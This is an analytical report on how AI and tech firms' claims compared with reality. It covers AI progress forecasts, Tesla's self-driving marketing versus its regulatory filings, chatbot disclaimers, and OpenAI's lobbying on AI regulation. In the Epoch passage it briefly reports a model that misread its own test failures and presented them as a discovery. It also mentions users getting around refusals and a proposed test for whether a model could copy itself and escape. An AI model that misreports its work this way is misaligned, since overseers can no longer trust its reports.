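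Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. That October he told an interviewer that the first prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added, when pressed, that it held "on many teams". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed this, estimating that AI wrote about half the code that Anthropic's staff added to shared projects, and about 90% only on a minority of teams. Counting every throwaway script might bring the total close to 90%, but few listeners would have understood the claim that way.

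The prediction came true, but late. *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, said in March 2026 that AI might well be writing 90% of all new code. The blogger had saved the quotation a year earlier, expecting to laugh at it. According to a newsletter headline in *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta* (Linford, 2026), Anthropic said in November 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of its own new code.

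Redwood Research was more troubled by Amodei's reluctance to admit that his prediction had been wrong than by the prediction itself. It recommended trusting Anthropic's precise written reports over its chief executive's offhand remarks, since more people check the reports. It also doubted that the share of code written by AI meant very much. AI makes it easy to produce code of little value, so engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code might be less than twice as productive as they would be without it. Redwood Research put the chance that AI takes over the world within ten years at roughly 20%, so it was not criticising Amodei for taking the technology too seriously.

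In April 2024, Elon Musk, who leads SpaceX, guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026, he said that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) accuses him of quietly moving the date by two years. The two predictions differ slightly, since the newer one leaves out physical work, but Musk did not explain what had gone wrong with the first.

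Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, raised expectations and then lowered them within a month. In early January 2025 he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning a system that matches people at most intellectual work). He added that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. About two weeks later, as rumours of a breakthrough spread online, he told his followers to "cut your expectations 100x" and wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not release it the next month.

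The two statements are compatible, because knowing how to build something is different from having built it. But Altman had helped create the excitement he then complained about. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction about agents as missed. That seems fair if joining the workforce means doing a job as an employee would, because when the Remote Labor Index first appeared in late 2025, the best agent could complete only 2.5% of its freelance projects. The grade is less fair if programming tools count, since many companies had adopted them by then, and Altman did say that agents "may" join the workforce.

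The same website counted only one of five settled predictions as correct. But it deliberately collects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, so the score is weak evidence of how accurate company leaders usually are.

In a prediction that is still unresolved, Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* found no other AI company with an official date for AGI.

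### How everyone else did

These predictions look less like hype when compared with other groups' forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were generally too optimistic, but only slightly. Someone who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have predicted progress well.

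| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by the research group METR | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
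| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026, with formal validation still to come |

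Forecasts were most wrong about AI's progress in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict that progress, and Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy". Todd had given a 7% chance of a famous problem being solved by the end of 2027. Scepticism about company hype did not prevent these errors and may have made them worse.

Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he had some interest in showing that the optimists were right. But he also reports his own failures, including a revenue forecast for the end of 2026 that may prove too high. The bigger problem is that the result depends on whose forecasts are counted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey of predictions for that year and found that the median answers were mostly close. Respondents expected a top score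 of 40% on FrontierMath, and the best system reached 40.7%, though their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. So people could forecast AI progress quite well a year ahead without relying on company leaders.

Forecasts could also overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, included dozens of measurable predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, calculated that the measurable parts had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was running at around $65 billion a year.

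Todd's "slightly" describes an average, and individual predictions vary considerably. Amodei's prediction about code fits the six-to-eighteen-month rule reasonably well, or narrowly misses it if Anthropic's own November figure is the first reliable one. Musk's prediction for 2025 does not fit, because he was offering a new date eight months after its deadline.

### The test on Epoch's own work

Most of the measures in Todd's comparison are test scores or amounts of money. Epoch AI, the research group that examined the 2025 survey, ran a test closer to employment by giving AI systems work that its own staff do. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Staff scored the results by the criteria they would use for a colleague, so a score of 100% would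 mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier criteria and missed the ones that mattered. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the systems it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the systems' abilities, a mistake that would require a human researcher to start again.

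Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none of the six met its standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A buyer could not have told from the benchmarks alone that both would fall short.

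Epoch is a small organisation whose staff do unusually demanding research, so an insurance office might get better results from the same models. But the broader Remote Labor Index shows similar results. The best model in the Center for AI Safety's update, Claude Fable 5, completed only 15.8% of freelance projects to a professional standard, though that is over six times the best score from less than eight months earlier.

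Todd's findings and Epoch's are compatible. AI can improve faster than almost anyone expected and still be unable to do a whole job, because an employer cannot use a report that is two-thirds right without paying someone to fix it. Hong and colleagues expect AI to take over each task once it can do it acceptably well. One basic chart-making task has already reached that point. They dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

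### Which claims were inflated

The clearest cases of inflation were claims about products already on sale that were false or misleading when the companies made them. Samsung's refrigerator could not recognise most food, not all of Apple's features were available, and Presto's customers were often talking to people rather than AI.

Claims that AI can do a professional's job were also inflated, though less so each year. Watson was nowhere near ready to advise on cancer in the 2010s. The best models of late 2026 can do large parts of a researcher's work, so a company could accurately advertise them as capable assistants, but not as replacements for Epoch's staff.

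Predictions about the general pace of AI progress were much less inflated than their reputation suggests. Company leaders tended to give dates that were too early, and Amodei and Musk were slow to admit it. But most people who ignored these leaders expected far too little progress, and their expectations for mathematics were wrong by decades.

A company's record on one kind of claim is therefore a poor guide to another. If someone learned from the Siri advertisement that technology companies exaggerate, and concluded that powerful AI must be a long way off, their reasoning would have been sensible, but they would have been badly surprised by 2026. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and trust a chief executive about the current product because they were right about the trend, when they may be wrong about what the product can do. These cases cannot show how common overclaiming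 is, because regulators, plaintiffs and journalists mostly record the claims that went wrong.

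## One product described differently to buyers and to regulators

Tesla has sold driver-assistance software under the name "Autopilot" since 2014, and in 2016 it added a more expensive package, "Full Self-Driving Capability" (FSD). Neither could safely drive a customer's car without a human watching. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, kept telling customers and investors that this would soon change, while the company's lawyers told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the software would still need a driver. Companies that exaggerate to buyers seldom give someone else an accurate account in writing, so Tesla's correspondence with the DMV is unusually good evidence of overclaiming.

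SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the human is driving and must watch the road the whole time, even while the car steers, brakes and accelerates. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but the human must take over when alerted. At Level 4, it needs no human within a limited area or set of conditions, and at Level 5 it can drive anywhere a person could.

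### Musk's promises and Tesla's letters

In 2016 Musk predicted that within two years an owner in Los Angeles would be able to summon a car from New York, according to Ars Technica. In April 2019 he told investors that Teslas would reach Level 5 by the end of 2020. In December 2020, by which time FSD cost $10,000, he said he was "extremely confident" of reaching Level 5 by the end of 2021.

Tesla had begun testing a beta version of the software with a few dozen owners that October, and the DMV asked whether the company planned to relax its rules on supervision. Tesla replied in November that the software was "not capable of recognizing or responding to" road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather, among other things. In December Eric Williams, a Tesla lawyer, wrote to the DMV about City Streets, the main feature in the test. He expected it to stay "largely unchanged"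 when every customer received it, and the final version to "continue to be an SAE Level 2, advanced driver-assistance feature" (Electrek, *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released*). On December 28 he described the whole FSD package as Level 2 too (Autoblog, 2021).

The California DMV (2021) released notes that Miguel Acosta, who ran its autonomous-vehicles branch, took on a call with Tesla on March 9, 2021. The DMV had asked CJ Moore, a Tesla representative, for an engineer's view of Musk's latest prediction. "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ," Acosta wrote. This is Acosta's summary, and Moore may have put it more gently. Tesla's staff said that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement, and they could not say whether that rate would get them to Level 5 by the end of the year. To move above Level 2, they said, the software would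 have to cover roughly one or two million miles for each driver intervention. The whole pilot had covered just over 153,000 miles, so even a perfect record would not have shown that the software was ready.

### Whether the statements contradict each other

Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) concluded that Tesla had one message for customers and investors and another for legal authorities. Electrek read the same letters and found no contradiction. Which reading is right depends on whether the statements come from the same firm, describe the same system in the same period, and cannot both be true.

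Musk's "extremely confident" statement and Williams's letter both date from December 2020. Musk was giving a delivery date for something customers had already paid for, so he was speaking for the firm in a way that a chief executive guessing at the odds of catastrophe is not. It is less clear whether the two men meant the same system. Electrek argues that Williams was describing one feature, City Streets, while Musk was talking about later software, and Williams did write that Tesla would develop "true autonomous features" at some point. But Tesla used the names loosely, and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2021), noted that the company also referred to City Streets as "Full Self-Driving".

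The two statements fail the last condition anyway, because Musk made a forecast and Williams described a feature. They could both have been right if Tesla had produced something much better within a year. Musk's forecast looks implausible given what Tesla's own staff told the DMV three months later, but that makes it an overclaim rather than a contradiction of what Williams said.

According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla's website began advertising a system in May 2021 that was designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Two months earlier, Tesla staff had told the DMV that they were still firmly at Level 2. The same firm was describing the same product in the same period. Both statements can be true only if "designed to" describes what Tesla hoped to build.

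### Tesla's defence

Tesla relied most heavily on its warnings. In a court filing quoted in KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026), the company wrote that nobody could buy or use either package without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous". It added that the DMV had called no customers as witnesses and had depended almost entirely on one law professor. These are good points, because the warnings existed and a regulator alleging that a company misled the public might be expected to call a member of the public to testify.

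Tesla also defended the names themselves. It had long maintained that "Autopilot" was meant to evoke aircraft systems, which still need a pilot. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that Tesla's lawyers said at a June 2024 hearing that "capability" referred to what the cars would do after future software updates. WardsAuto notes that Tesla called the term "self-driving" aspirational. The company later argued that "no reasonable person" would take "Full Self-Driving" literally. OpenAI had used almost the same words about ChatGPT's output in the Georgia defamation case.

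The last two arguments are hard to reconcile. If the name was a promise about the future, Tesla wanted buyers to take it seriously, and some presumably paid thousands of dollars because they did. It is unclear what those buyers were paying for if no reasonable person would believe the promise.

The DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016, and Tesla said it had relied on this "implicit approval", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). Tesla also claimed that the state's advertising rules restricted truthful speech protected by the First Amendment. The correspondence partly supports Tesla's complaint about the DMV's delay, though the delay has no bearing on whether the names were accurate. In April 2021 Acosta warned Tesla that public misunderstanding of the technology "can have tragic consequences" and encouraged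 clear communication, but he did not ask the company to change the name.

### The ruling and what followed

The DMV opened its investigation in May 2021 and filed a complaint in July 2022. A regulator often needs an administrative law judge's approval to discipline a licence holder, as Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* explains. Judge Juliet Cox refused to dismiss the case in 2024, heard five days of evidence in July 2025 and issued a proposed decision that November.

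Cox found that the name "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", according to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, an account openly hostile to Tesla that quotes the decision. She found that "Autopilot" was not "unambiguously false", but that Tesla's use of it belonged to "a long but unlawful tradition" of companies using ambiguity to mislead people while keeping some deniability. She also rejected Tesla's reading of the website sentence as a statement of future intent, because Tesla had written it in the present tense, so on her reading the website and the March call do contradict each other.

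Cox proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. She decided against ordering refunds because nobody had established how much money customers had lost. The DMV adopted her findings on December 16, 2025, but it permanently set aside the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to stop misusing "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing, and the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on February 17 that there would be no suspension.

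Four days before that confirmation, Tesla sued to overturn the ruling. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* suggests that the company feared the finding would hurt its robotaxi plans and its defence in crash lawsuits. That seems likely, but Tesla would also have sued if it believed the finding was wrong.

### Whether the names made drivers too trusting

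A misleading name is dangerous only if drivers act on it, and the evidence that they do is weaker than one might expect from the ruling. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPilot Assist. *Tesla's Autopilot Found Most Likely to Confuse Drivers on Safety* (Claims Journal, 2019) reports that 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, against 33% or fewer for each of the others. The difference must come from the names, because the researchers gave people nothing else. But most of those people did not drive a Tesla, and owners learn about the system in other ways.

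After Germany's vehicle regulator objected to the name "Autopilot" in 2016, Tesla commissioned a survey of 675 German customers, and Fortune (2016) reported that the vast majority understood they had to stay in control. A German court still ruled the branding misleading in July 2020, though InsideEVs notes that Tesla has beaten such allegations in some countries. In the California case, Tesla's own polling expert found that the names at least partly confused roughly a third of buyers, according to Electrek.

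Drivers can understand the rule without following it. In a 2022 IIHS survey of regular users, 42% of Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, as did 53% of Super Cruise users but only 12% of ProPilot users. Super Cruise has a much milder name than Autopilot but lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, so how a system behaves may matter at least as much as its name.

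Courts have said little about whether the name "Autopilot" leads drivers to trust the system too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Florida ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal crash with Autopilot engaged, and a judge upheld the award in February 2026. Jurors assigned the driver two-thirds of the blame and Tesla one-third. The driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone, testified that he trusted the technology too much. His testimony is good evidence of excessive trust in one case, but the jury did not decide whether the name had caused it. Other juries have had little chance to consider the question because Tesla settled at least four similar lawsuits after the verdict, and another in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

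### Chatbots and their terms of service

Chatbot companies advertise their products for serious uses but disclaim those uses in their terms of service. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" on its launch page and recommended the model for questions about health. In its terms of use at the time, OpenAI told people not to rely on ChatGPT's output "as a sole source of truth or factual information", or as a substitute for professional advice.

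In October 2025, Microsoft announced that its Copilot assistant would base health answers on credible sources such as Harvard Health and help people find a doctor. In consumer terms updated the same month, it described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and warned people not to rely on it for important advice. After reporters noticed the wording in 2026, Microsoft called it outdated and promised to change it.

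OpenAI's two statements can both be true, because even an expert can be wrong and a sensible patient gets a second opinion. The launch page also said that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional. Microsoft's statements are much harder to reconcile, because finding a doctor is not entertainment. The most likely explanation is that lawyers kept an old clause without checking what the product had become, which is careless but not deliberate deception.

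Tesla made its accurate statements to a regulator in private correspondence, while a chatbot's terms are public and customers agree to them, usually without reading them. OpenAI also puts a short warning about mistakes on the page where people type. That may help explain why disclaimers worked for OpenAI in Georgia but not for Tesla in California. The Georgia user also knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, whereas Cox considered what an ordinary buyer might conclude from a name. A warning can qualify a vague claim about intelligence, but it has to contradict a name like "Full Self-Driving".

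### Glosslighting, "reasoning" and "AGI"

LaCroix and colleagues use *glosslighting* to mean a kind of strategic polysemy in which a speaker uses a familiar term in a narrow technical sense while it still evokes the familiar meaning. They distinguish it from the ordinary flexibility of words, which misleads nobody. "Autopilot" fits their account very well, since drivers may take it to mean that the car drives itself, and Tesla can point to the aviation sense. Cox's phrase about ambiguity and deniability describes nearly the same thing. "Full Self-Driving" does not fit. A Level 2 car does not fully drive itself in any technical sense, so Tesla had to describe full self-driving as something still to come.

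"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", a 2022 paper by Google researchers, described a method that gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Despite its title, the paper left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'". OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek later wrote of improved reasoning in their technical reports, where the evidence was better scores on standard tests. Some developers now offer a "thinking" setting that makes the model produce more text before it answers.

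The charge is only partly fair. The Google researchers stated their doubt in the paper, before anyone challenged them. A buyer who hears "reasoning" mostly wants to know whether the model can solve hard problems, and the best models of 2026 clearly can. The word is more misleading about how the model solves them. The technical definition doesn't guarantee that the written steps are a faithful record of the model's thinking, so someone who assumes they are may believe the model is easier to supervise than it is.

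"AGI" is a different problem because it has several definitions and no standard one. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's contract with Microsoft needed a more definite test, since Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's newest technology once AGI arrived. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, since an unintelligent product could be useful enough to make that much and OpenAI could give a brilliant one away.

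Two revisions have made the deal between OpenAI and Microsoft depend much less on whether OpenAI reaches AGI. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would last until 2032 either way. In April 2026, they changed the terms again so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run to 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress.

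Sam Altman's public statements about AGI have also shifted. In August 2025, seven months after his confident blog post about building AGI, he said that it was "not a super useful term". He may have changed his mind, and many researchers share the later view. But a lawmaker who hears that AGI is close may imagine machines replacing most workers, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed in 2023 to define it by a profit target. The public did not learn of that target until December 2024.

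LaCroix and colleagues work from examples and do not measure what listeners take these words to mean. The driver surveys are better evidence that a product's name can mislead, at least for cars. They do not show whether "reasoning" and "AGI" mislead lawmakers to the same degree.

### The effect on regulators

California requires a company to get a DMV permit before it puts cars with Level 3 or higher automation on public roads, and companies testing such cars there must report how often a human has to take over. Tesla avoided both requirements by describing its software as Level 2. The description was accurate, so the DMV could not demand a permit or accuse Tesla of lying to it, and could only challenge the advertising. Meanwhile, some customers were using the software as if it were Level 3 or above.

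The label also affects liability. At Level 2 the driver is responsible for the car, so a company that tells regulators its system is Level 2 is also building a defence it can use after a crash. That defence has limits, since the Florida jury still found Tesla partly to blame.

In the United States, software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, and regulators judge that intention partly by what the maker says. A company can therefore help keep its chatbot under lighter rules by describing it as a source of general information. OpenAI made a related argument in Europe about whether its models were high-risk.

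The DMV took four years and nine months from opening its investigation to announcing that Tesla had complied. By then, Tesla had used the name "Autopilot" for more than eleven years. Tesla had also begun to deliver some of what Musk promised. It was running robotaxis without drivers in several cities in Texas and Florida by November 2026, although the software it sold to customers still needed supervision. Musk's earlier dates were still wrong by years, and Tesla's own staff had doubted them.

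Buyers have had trouble getting a remedy. On October 16, 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of Californians sue Tesla together over its claim that cars built since October 2016 had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. The judges held that the plaintiffs could not show that every buyer had seen the claim, and did not decide whether it was false, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. If the decision stands, a company that spreads its claims across websites, interviews and social media will be harder to sue than one that prints a single claim on every box.

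Regulators in Europe had more leverage because Tesla needed their approval before it could sell FSD there. The Dutch authority approved a more restricted version in April 2026 and said publicly that a car with the software "is not self-driving". Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that by October Tesla had renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites. Tesla kept the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its American website.

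## What AI developers told lawmakers about risk and regulation

Tesla gave its regulator a more sober account than it gave its customers. OpenAI's record with lawmakers is harder to interpret, because since 2022 the company has asked governments both to regulate AI and to limit that regulation. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman warned a US Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and proposed that the government license the most powerful models. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had sent European officials a seven-page paper asking them to keep its models out of the strictest part of a new law.

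Those two requests may be compatible, depending on which systems and rules OpenAI was discussing each time. A company can sincerely want tough rules for dangerous future systems and light ones for the systems it sells today.

### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, classifies most AI systems by their use. Systems for "high-risk" purposes, such as screening job applicants, must meet requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly, since the same model can both write a poem and rank applicants. Wording in some drafts suggested that such models were inherently high risk.

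*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) uses the European Commission's records of its dealings with OpenAI, obtained by TIME, to trace what the company wanted. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met officials in Brussels and said they were concerned that more and more systems would count as high-risk by default. A Commission source complained that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". OpenAI gave its position that September, writing, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but accepting that people could use its abilities for high-risk purposes. Microsoft and Google had already argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that apply a model to a risky task rather than on those that build it.

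The European Parliament approved its version of the Act on June 14, 2023. It matched several of OpenAI's requests.

| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's text, June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default | No default label, but a shorter set of duties for "foundation models" |
| Drop an amendment making a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work | The amendment is absent |
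| Exempt minor uses in work and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | An exemption for systems that only assist human decisions or do not materially affect them |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". On these points it did, but that does not show that OpenAI caused the changes. Two much larger companies were lobbying for the same thing, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between the paper and the vote, forced legislators to rethink how the Act should handle general-purpose AI. OpenAI says policymakers had asked for its views. The best evidence of influence is the exemption for minor uses, which appeared after OpenAI raised that specific concern, though other companies may have raised it too.

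Parliament's text was also only a negotiating position. The final Act, in force since August 2024, kept general-purpose models out of the automatic high-risk category but gave the most powerful ones heavier duties, including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents. OpenAI therefore avoided automatic high-risk classification but became subject to these duties, which were closer to what Altman had described in Washington.

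OpenAI's claim about GPT-3 was reasonable. GPT-3 was weak by later standards, and most of the danger in using it to rank job applicants came from that use rather than from the model itself. OpenAI was less convincing when it cited its own precautions as a reason for lighter regulation. The paper called OpenAI's approach to mitigating risk "industry-leading", and in March 2023 its staff told Commission officials that they could adjust the AI's instructions so that it refused to explain how to make dangerous substances. Researchers were already showing that users could get around such refusals with the right prompts.

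Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital-rights group Access Now, found OpenAI's position confusing. He said the company asked politicians to regulate it and boasted of its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum. His criticism is partly fair, since a law requiring what OpenAI already did would have required little change. But the high-risk rules went well beyond those measures.

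In May 2023, about a week after his Senate appearance, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. He withdrew the warning within days. The warning did not strictly contradict his call for licensing, although it looks bad beside it. He had asked the senators for rules on models above a certain level of ability, and the European drafts covered much more.

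### Altman's changing advice to Congress

Speaking to senators in 2023, Altman suggested a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold, along with internal and external testing before release (SiliconANGLE, 2023). When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences. He also wanted "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed", including one for whether it could copy itself and escape, and independent audits to check the results, according to a transcript posted by Hygo News.

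Senators on the committee, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, backed the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* objected that the licensing plan was not ready. IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, who also testified (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), asked Congress instead to regulate risky uses of AI and not the technology itself. OpenAI had made nearly the same argument in Brussels.

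Altman's tone had softened by January 2024. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said AGI might arrive in the "reasonably close-ish future" but would "change the world much less than we all think", CNBC Africa reports. VentureBeat contrasted this with his earlier writing about the "grievous harm" such technology could do. That December, he told a New York Times conference that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and would "matter much less", according to The Verge's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*.

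He gave a partial explanation at the same conference, saying that many of the safety concerns OpenAI had raised "don't come at the AGI moment". On this account, the great dangers would come with a later, more powerful system, and reaching AGI is a smaller step than people had supposed. This reconciles the statements only by changing what "AGI" means. A lawmaker who had learned in 2023 to associate the term with grave danger could easily have taken the Davos remarks to mean that the danger had lessened.

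Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a hearing about winning the AI race against China. Fortune (2025) reported that he warned against letting ill-considered rules slow American companies down. According to Tech Policy Press, he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry. Other accounts say he objected to requiring government approval before release. Either objection conflicts with his 2023 proposals, which included both compulsory tests and a government licence. He also suggested in 2025 that the industry could work out the right standards on its own, as IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, noted.

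OpenAI set out its reasons most fully three months later, in a public summary of a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. The company made three main arguments:

- Chinese developers would ignore American state laws and gain from any that held back their US competitors.
- States were considering about 1,000 AI bills, and a patchwork of different rules could slow innovation without improving safety.
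- Small companies could not afford compliance work designed for large ones.

OpenAI (2025) also told Newsom that it had "consistently argued" for consistent federal guidelines. The company had consistently wanted the federal government to set the guidelines, but it did not mention how much its view of what they should contain had changed since 2023.

All three arguments have some merit, and competition with China could lead an honest person to accept more risk. But OpenAI's support for binding rules fell as AI became more powerful and the danger it had described was, if anything, getting closer. Politics explains the timing better. In 2023 the senators wanted a regulator, whereas in 2025 the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, called standards a "code word for regulation". At both hearings Altman gave advice that most of his audience was ready to accept, though he may have believed it each time.

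Altman made the two statements two years apart, so he changed his position rather than contradicting himself. The shift would be easier to excuse as a change of mind if OpenAI had said plainly that it no longer wanted what he had proposed.

### SB 1047

California came closer than Congress to passing the kind of rules Altman had described. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form it applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train, a scale that few if any models had reached. Their developers would have had several duties:

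1. Before training, protect the model against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely.
2. Before release, assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as a weapon that kills many people or a cyberattack on infrastructure costing at least $500 million.
3. Withhold the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.
4. Hire an outside auditor every year, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

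The attorney general could have sued companies that broke these rules. The bill also put obligations on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this with later state laws that cover only developers.

The four largest developers to write about the bill took quite different positions.

| Company | Position in 2024 | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
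| Meta | Opposed (June) | The bill would make AI "less safe", endanger openly published models and depend on standards that did not exist |
| Google | Proposed substantial changes | The bill needed amending before it could work |
| Anthropic | Support if amended (July), then cautious approval (August) | Punish companies for catastrophes instead of prescribing safety work in advance; drop a planned new state agency |
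| OpenAI | Opposed (August 21) | Congress should make these rules; the bill would drive engineers out of California |

Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's suggestions. He removed the new agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Dario Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain of this. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said California should probably pass it.

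OpenAI wrote its letter on the same day Amodei wrote his, so it opposed the weakened version of the bill. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any of the bill's provisions. Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that Altman had often called for regulation but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

OpenAI had a respectable case for leaving the matter to Congress, and it endorsed several modest federal bills that summer. But Congress had no comparable bill close to passing. Nine months later, Altman spoke against the strictest kind of rule in Congress too, which makes the argument look weaker in hindsight.

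Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This was an argument for a broader law, or at least a different one. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor notes that he vetoed the bill amid industry opposition, but it is unclear from his message how much the companies' letters influenced him.

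### Opposing the bill and fearing the risk

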